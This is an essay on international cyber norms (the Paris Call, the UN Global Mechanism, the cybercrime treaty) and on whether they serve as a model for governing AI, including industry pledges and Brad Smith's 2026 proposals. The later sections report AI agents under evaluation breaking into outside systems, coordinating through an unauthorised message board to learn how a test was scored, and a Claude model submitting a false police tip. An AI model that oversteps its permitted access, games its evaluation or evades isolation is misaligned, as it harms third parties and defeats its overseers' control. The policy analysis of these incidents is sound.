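The United States did not join the Paris Call in 2018. A State Department spokesperson said that it supported the aims but "had reservations with certain elements of the text", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.: U.S. backs 'objectives' of Paris cyber document, efforts will continue* (2018). Participants in the Carnegie workshop thought Washington would have been more likely to join if it had helped write the text. Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President's Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021) gave another reason, that a commitment against spreading malicious software is tricky for a government that carries out offensive operations.

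The text of the Paris Call had not changed by November 2021, but there was a new administration in Washington, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced in Paris that the United States would join. President Biden had promised to work more closely with other countries, and he also needed to repair relations with France after a dispute over a submarine deal with Australia. In *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security* (2021), State Department spokesperson Ned Price said that the decision did "not mark a change" in policy, and that the United States would read the "broadly framed language" in line with its existing commitments. He added that making rules for states was uniquely the job of states. The United States, the world's leading cyber power, could therefore join without giving up anything, while still rejecting the idea that companies should help to write the rules.

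Russia, China, India, Iran and North Korea have not joined the declaration. Ruhl and colleagues suggest that Russia and China may dislike its support for the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei signed in 2019, but some other supporters questioned its sincerity. The organisers had no good way to check, because joining requires only a statement of support.

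### The working groups

France tried to make the principles more practical. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, produced a guide to countering election interference. Six working groups followed in November 2020. Microsoft led the one on international norms with the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence, and the group published its recommendations as the Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021).

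Its participants found existing norms "fuzzy" and recommended gathering the most important ones in a single document. They wanted a clearer definition of critical infrastructure and a larger role for civil society. They also advised presenting any new norm as an interpretation of an old one, because many governments are hostile to new norms. The recommendations did not necessarily represent the views of the French foreign ministry, and they did not bind the other supporters. GMF's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* argued that each group needed concrete goals.

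### The UN talks since 2017

After the 2017 failure, the General Assembly approved two rival groups. The United States sponsored another expert group of 25 states, and Russia sponsored an "open-ended working group" that any UN member could join. Both reached agreement in 2021. The expert group's report gave examples of critical infrastructure that states should not attack, including health care, energy, water and elections.

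A second open-ended group ended in July 2025 with a report that every state accepted, but negotiators had removed much of its substance. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) compares the drafts and shows that states dropped proposals for oversight of commercial spyware and a list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also put off adopting a voluntary checklist for carrying out the existing norms. A proposal on disclosing software flaws failed to win enough support, eight years after Smith asked for a duty to report them.

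The group's main achievement was to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026, under Egriselda López of El Salvador. It will meet every year and review how it works every five years. Two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on helping poorer states build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

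A permanent forum spares diplomats from repeatedly negotiating each forum's replacement, but it does not settle the argument over a treaty. At the July session the Russian delegation again called for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association. Western governments still want to carry out existing norms. Since every decision requires consensus, any state can block either course. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) therefore recommends judging the forum by smaller results, such as whether its directory of national contacts works in a crisis.

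Companies and researchers have a weaker position here than in the Paris Call. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for blocked organisations, but EU Cyber Direct gives the same total. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. The smaller groups may still invite outside experts, though states disagree about how freely.

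### The cybercrime treaty

The UN now has a binding treaty on cybercrime, but it does not regulate what a state's own soldiers and spies do to other countries, so it is no substitute for the treaty Smith wanted. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia had proposed, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. Members must outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud, and help each other collect electronic evidence.

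Cybercrime and state cyber operations overlap because governments sometimes shelter criminal hackers or use them as proxies. The United States and the EU wanted the 2025 report to address this. According to Digital Watch, Russia and China replied that crime belonged in the separate cybercrime talks. The final text says only that criminal activity "could potentially" affect international peace.

### Have the norms changed what states do?

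States have continued to attack civilian infrastructure since 2018. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Tens of thousands of customers across Europe lost their connections, and 5,800 German wind turbines could no longer be controlled remotely. In December 2025 attackers damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and tried to disrupt a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The power and heating stayed on. The Polish government blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence.

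The Polish case is the clearer breach, if the government is right about who was responsible. Ukraine's army used the Viasat network, so Russia could claim it was a military target, whereas Poland was not at war.

China's conduct is harder to classify. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier, to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis. China denies this. The 2015 norm forbids damaging critical infrastructure, but hackers who have only gained access have not yet damaged it. The United States raised this practice in the 2025 talks, but the final report leaves it out because there was no consensus.

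These cases show that the norms do not reliably prevent attacks. They cannot show how many attacks there would have been without the norms, because states keep their operations secret and nobody can count the attacks they decided against. In 2020, Ruhl and colleagues thought that states seemed to respect some norms, such as the one against corrupting financial data, but that the norm protecting critical infrastructure was more tenuous. The restraint on financial data may not be due to the norm, since most governments depend on the same financial system and have their own reasons to leave it alone.

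Later assessments are no more encouraging. In 2023 the Belfer Center's *Advancing Cyber Norms Unilaterally* called clear norms for states "elusive" and attributed this to the lack of enforcement, though it described the Paris Call as perhaps the best tool available. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, wrote that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to make rules.

The best argument for the norms is that they give governments a standard to cite when they name an attacker. In July 2022 hackers shut down many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran and expelled Iran's diplomats that September. The White House backed Albania and said Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. Without an agreed norm, this would have been only a complaint by two of Iran's opponents. That norm was the UN's, however,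 and the Paris Call would have been less useful against Iran, which never signed it.

Having a standard to cite did not stop the attacks. On 9 September, two days after Albania cut ties, hackers hit an Albanian border-control system, and Albania blamed Iran again. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry the same day.

Ruhl and colleagues hope that norms can influence even countries that reject them. They point out that the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet adopted a policy of not using them outside the Korean peninsula. But the Trump administration had cancelled that policy a few weeks before their assessment appeared, and Biden restored it in 2022.

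Governments at least act as though the wording matters. In the 2025 talks, Russia and Iran resisted linking the use of commercial hacking tools to the UN norms because they feared the link would make voluntary norms look binding. Negotiators also deleted a sentence saying that conduct inconsistent with the norms undermines international peace. A government could have quoted that sentence when accusing an attacker.

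## How has the idea been applied to AI, and does the comparison hold?

In September 2019 Smith extended the Digital Geneva Convention to AI. He told The Telegraph that such a convention was needed to protect civilians and soldiers from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. His 2017 proposal had covered only civilians, and only in peacetime. The 2019 version was closer to the real Geneva Conventions, which also protect soldiers.

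Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, although it keeps asking for a binding treaty on cyber operations.

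In 2021, the ICRC recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. Because the ICRC proposed it, this is probably the closest proposal to a Geneva Convention for AI. Like Smith's treaty, it would bind states, but it covers only one use of AI and places no duties on the companies that build general-purpose models.

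### What AI companies have pledged

The industry part of Smith's plan has successors too. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, TikTok and X, as well as Google and Amazon, which had not signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018. The elections accord dealt with realistic fake audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or mislead people about how to vote.

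The companies made eight commitments. They would develop tools to limit the risk, assess their own models, try to detect fakes on their platforms and respond "appropriately". They would also share what they learned with each other, tell the public about their policies, consult civil society and support public education. No commitment required a company to take down a particular fake, and the accord had no penalties or outside checks. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research institute, reviewed the companies' performance in 2025 and criticised this lack of accountability.

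A broader pledge followed on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into outside computer systems. At the White House, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the idea and circulated a draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

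The document is one page long and originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced dates for the document's four points, which The Jerusalem Post lists in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| What each company would do | Date |
|---|---|
| Adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, so that it does not enter outside systems unexpectedly | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
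| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditor and the dates improve on the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which has neither. But each company hires its own auditor, and Sunil (2026) notes in *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* that the agreement is not legally enforceable and carries no penalties. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the new deadlines "binding", but it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed one. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

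Opinions differed on whether this was enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) thought it was in many ways a positive step, but that it left open questions about how to govern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

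Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, which the companies agreed to in the weeks before 4 December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted the ten principles after King Charles hosted a meeting on AI in Scotland. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone, so Microsoft evidently doesn't object to voluntary pledges as such.

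### Cyber policy as a blueprint

The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that works with the Paris Call's supporters, has made the most detailed case for carrying cyber policy over to AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) set out this case in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

They consider cyber policy a better guide than nuclear, chemical or aviation rules, because computer security changes as quickly as AI and rests on similar technical foundations. Their other reason is that AI had not yet changed the basic nature of cyberattacks. It had made attacks faster and more frequent and let less skilled people carry them out, but the attackers' aims and targets had stayed much the same. They conclude that governments should first check whether existing rules cover a new danger, and write new ones only where they do not.

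The methods they would carry over include:

- Regular talks between governments, with named contacts, to build trust and prevent misunderstandings.
- Existing international law, applied to the ways people use AI.
- A larger role for companies, researchers and civil society in making policy.
- Practical cooperation through emergency response teams and police networks. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, for example, has 68 members, and an Interpol centre has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries.
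- Clear rules and platforms for reporting AI incidents, with some reporting mandatory.

Practical cooperation looks like the easiest part of the proposal to apply to AI. A response team can help a hospital restore its computers without a treaty, and without first finding out who attacked the hospital or whether the attacker was a person or an AI model.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet acknowledge that the rest of cyber diplomacy's record is less encouraging. They describe UN negotiations that take years and often end in voluntary norms without enforcement, technical standards that overlap, and governments that seldom name attackers in public. They also surveyed 50 people, mostly from Europe and North America. The two lessons respondents chose most often were that distrust and uneven participation had held back cyber talks, and that treaties matter for harmonising laws and helping countries cooperate.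 The case for the blueprint therefore rests more on cyber diplomacy's methods than on its results.

Microsoft has been a strategic partner of the Forum since 2018. It helped pay for the work, and one of its policy directors contributed. To support the claim that cyber policy is relevant to AI, Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a chapter from a book that Microsoft published. It notes that cybersecurity came up as an area worth considering, given the international efforts to govern it and "a perception of mixed results". Two security companies, Trend Micro and WithSecure, also gave money. Companies that sell cyber defence have an obvious interest in the conclusion that AI calls for more of it, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

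A bigger limitation is that the blueprint deals with people who use AI to do harm and excludes harm from systems that malfunction. It also favours monitoring how people use models over having developers try to anticipate every danger. That was a reasonable choice in early 2025, when criminals and spies were the main concern, but it is less useful when an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to.

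### Treaties for developers

Other proposals focus on AI developers. Rice and Lindsey Curtet mention a 2023 proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an international agency modelled on the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI described an authority that would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their models.

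Nuclear-style inspection suits AI better than it suits cyberweapons. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, whereas a few people can write an attack tool on ordinary computers. But a finished model is a file, and once somebody has copied it, inspectors can no more count the copies than they can count copies of EternalBlue.

According to Sunil, Altman has more recently argued that the benefits of AI justify some risk and that regulation should be light, although he does not accept "the really catastrophic risks".

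One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. It obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. However, it leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and these exceptions cover most of what Smith wanted to restrain in 2017.

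### Smith's call for safety rules

In a BBC interview released on 11 October 2026, Smith asked for global safety rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, lists three measures:

- **An emergency brake** for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. The companies running the models would have one, and so would the cloud services on which the models run.
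- **A legal duty to write incident reports.** If agents "break loose" and enter somebody's systems, the victim would have to hear about it, as victims of data breaches already do.
- **Government evaluation before release.** Official evaluators would sign off frontier models, much as inspectors certify aircraft. Smith called this the biggest and most important of the three.

Smith considered voluntary pledges such as the White House agreement a good step but no longer enough. Two days later, in Dublin, he told reporters that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

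Smith wanted Britain to lead because he considered its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. He also thought the US government was more willing to listen to Britain than to the EU. The institute already tests models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the developers. It would need new legal powers to refuse to approve a model.

Trump has given a reason to doubt that this would work, telling reporters that it was very hard to have outsiders "get into these models" because they are so complex, as Duball reports. The objection seems inconsistent with an agreement that requires outside auditors, but it has some merit. A model's evaluators may not know which of its abilities will matter, whereas a dairy inspector knows which bacteria to look for. An academic who answered the Paris Peace Forum's survey thought the risks of regulating in advance outweighed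 the benefits but, expecting governments to do so anyway, wanted the rules to expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

News accounts of the October interview do not mention Smith linking these rules to the Digital Geneva Convention. He drew comparisons with milk cartons, washing machines and aircraft. Smith advocated both plans, and their aims are similar, but they work differently.

| | Digital Geneva Convention, 2017 | Smith's AI rules, 2026 |
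|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | States | Companies that develop or run AI |
| What the rules restrict | Mainly acts, such as attacks on civilians | Mainly products: releasing a frontier model without approval, or running certain systems without a brake |
| How breaches come to light | Experts trace an attack afterwards | Evaluators test models beforehand, and companies report incidents |
| What Microsoft could gain | Customers' trust, and fewer secret flaws in its products | Common rules for its competitors, and demand for containment tools |

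### Attacks that no state ordered

The 2026 incidents show why the difference in who must comply matters. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although the test was supposed to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

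Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

No government ordered these attacks, so none would have broken the treaty Smith proposed in 2017, and his attribution body would have had no state to name. A treaty could make governments responsible for supervising their developers, but that is a different kind of agreement from a promise not to attack.

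Rules for developers are easier to enforce because a government can fine a company in its own territory, inspect its records and take it to court, none of which it can easily do to a foreign intelligence service. The United States can regulate a company in California without China's agreement, but it needs China's cooperation if it wants the same rules to apply to Chinese developers. It would also still have to decide what to do about its own army's models. Smith's October measures leave military models to the autonomous-weapons talks and whatever remains of the 2017 agenda.

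### Restricting a capability

The treaty Smith proposed in 2017 would have let states keep cyberweapons but restricted how they built and used them. Requiring approval before an AI model is released goes further, since it could keep a model off the market before anyone has misused it. This makes sense if a model can do serious damage without anyone intending it, because a ban on attacks deters only people considering an attack. But withholding a model also takes the capability away from honest users. For example, a model that finds software flaws is as useful to people repairing them as to an intruder.

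The closest parallel in the 2017 plan is the rule against stockpiling vulnerabilities, which also covered what a government possessed rather than what it had done. Compliance with that rule would have been very hard to verify. AI may be easier to verify because evaluators can test a model if its developer gives them access, but they can test only the models they know about. An emergency brake also does little once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the copies may run on computers that neither the developer nor a cloud company controls.

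### Testing beforehand and tracing afterwards

Finding the culprit was much easier in the 2026 cases than after a typical state cyberattack. Developers hold records of what their agents did, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the intrusions, whereas governments rarely acknowledge hacking each other.

The weak point is the delay before the developer notices an incident or tells anyone. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model submitted a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A duty to inform victims would address this, and of Smith's three measures it seems the best supported by events. It also doesn't require deciding which state was responsible, the question that usually holds up attribution.

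Requiring approval before release would have helped less, because the agents broke out during tests, before such a rule would have applied. More testing would also create more opportunities for the same accident unless the test environments improved. The emergency brake, as Constantin describes it, would apply to AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, but an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation may control neither. Nadella's version was broader. According to Sunil, he wrote that developers should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start, and that any authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This would have covered the test agents if someone had been watching them.

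### What Microsoft stands to gain

Critics suspected in 2017 that Microsoft was promoting rules that suited its business, and its AI proposals raise the same question. Smith wants brakes in cloud infrastructure, and Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers. Nadella wants the industry to "standardize on" containment technology. If the standard resembles something Microsoft already sells, its competitors will have to catch up. Large companies can also absorb the cost of government testing more easily than small ones, though how much this matters depends on how capable a model must be before the rules apply.

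Predictable rules also have commercial value. In July 2026, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). A published test that every developer has to pass would be easier to plan around.

The 2017 treaty would mainly have restrained intelligence agencies, whereas the 2026 rules would apply to Microsoft, which builds AI models and has invested heavily in OpenAI. A delayed release would cost the company money, and an incident report could embarrass it. Smith is now asking governments to regulate his own industry, so this proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving than his 2017 one.
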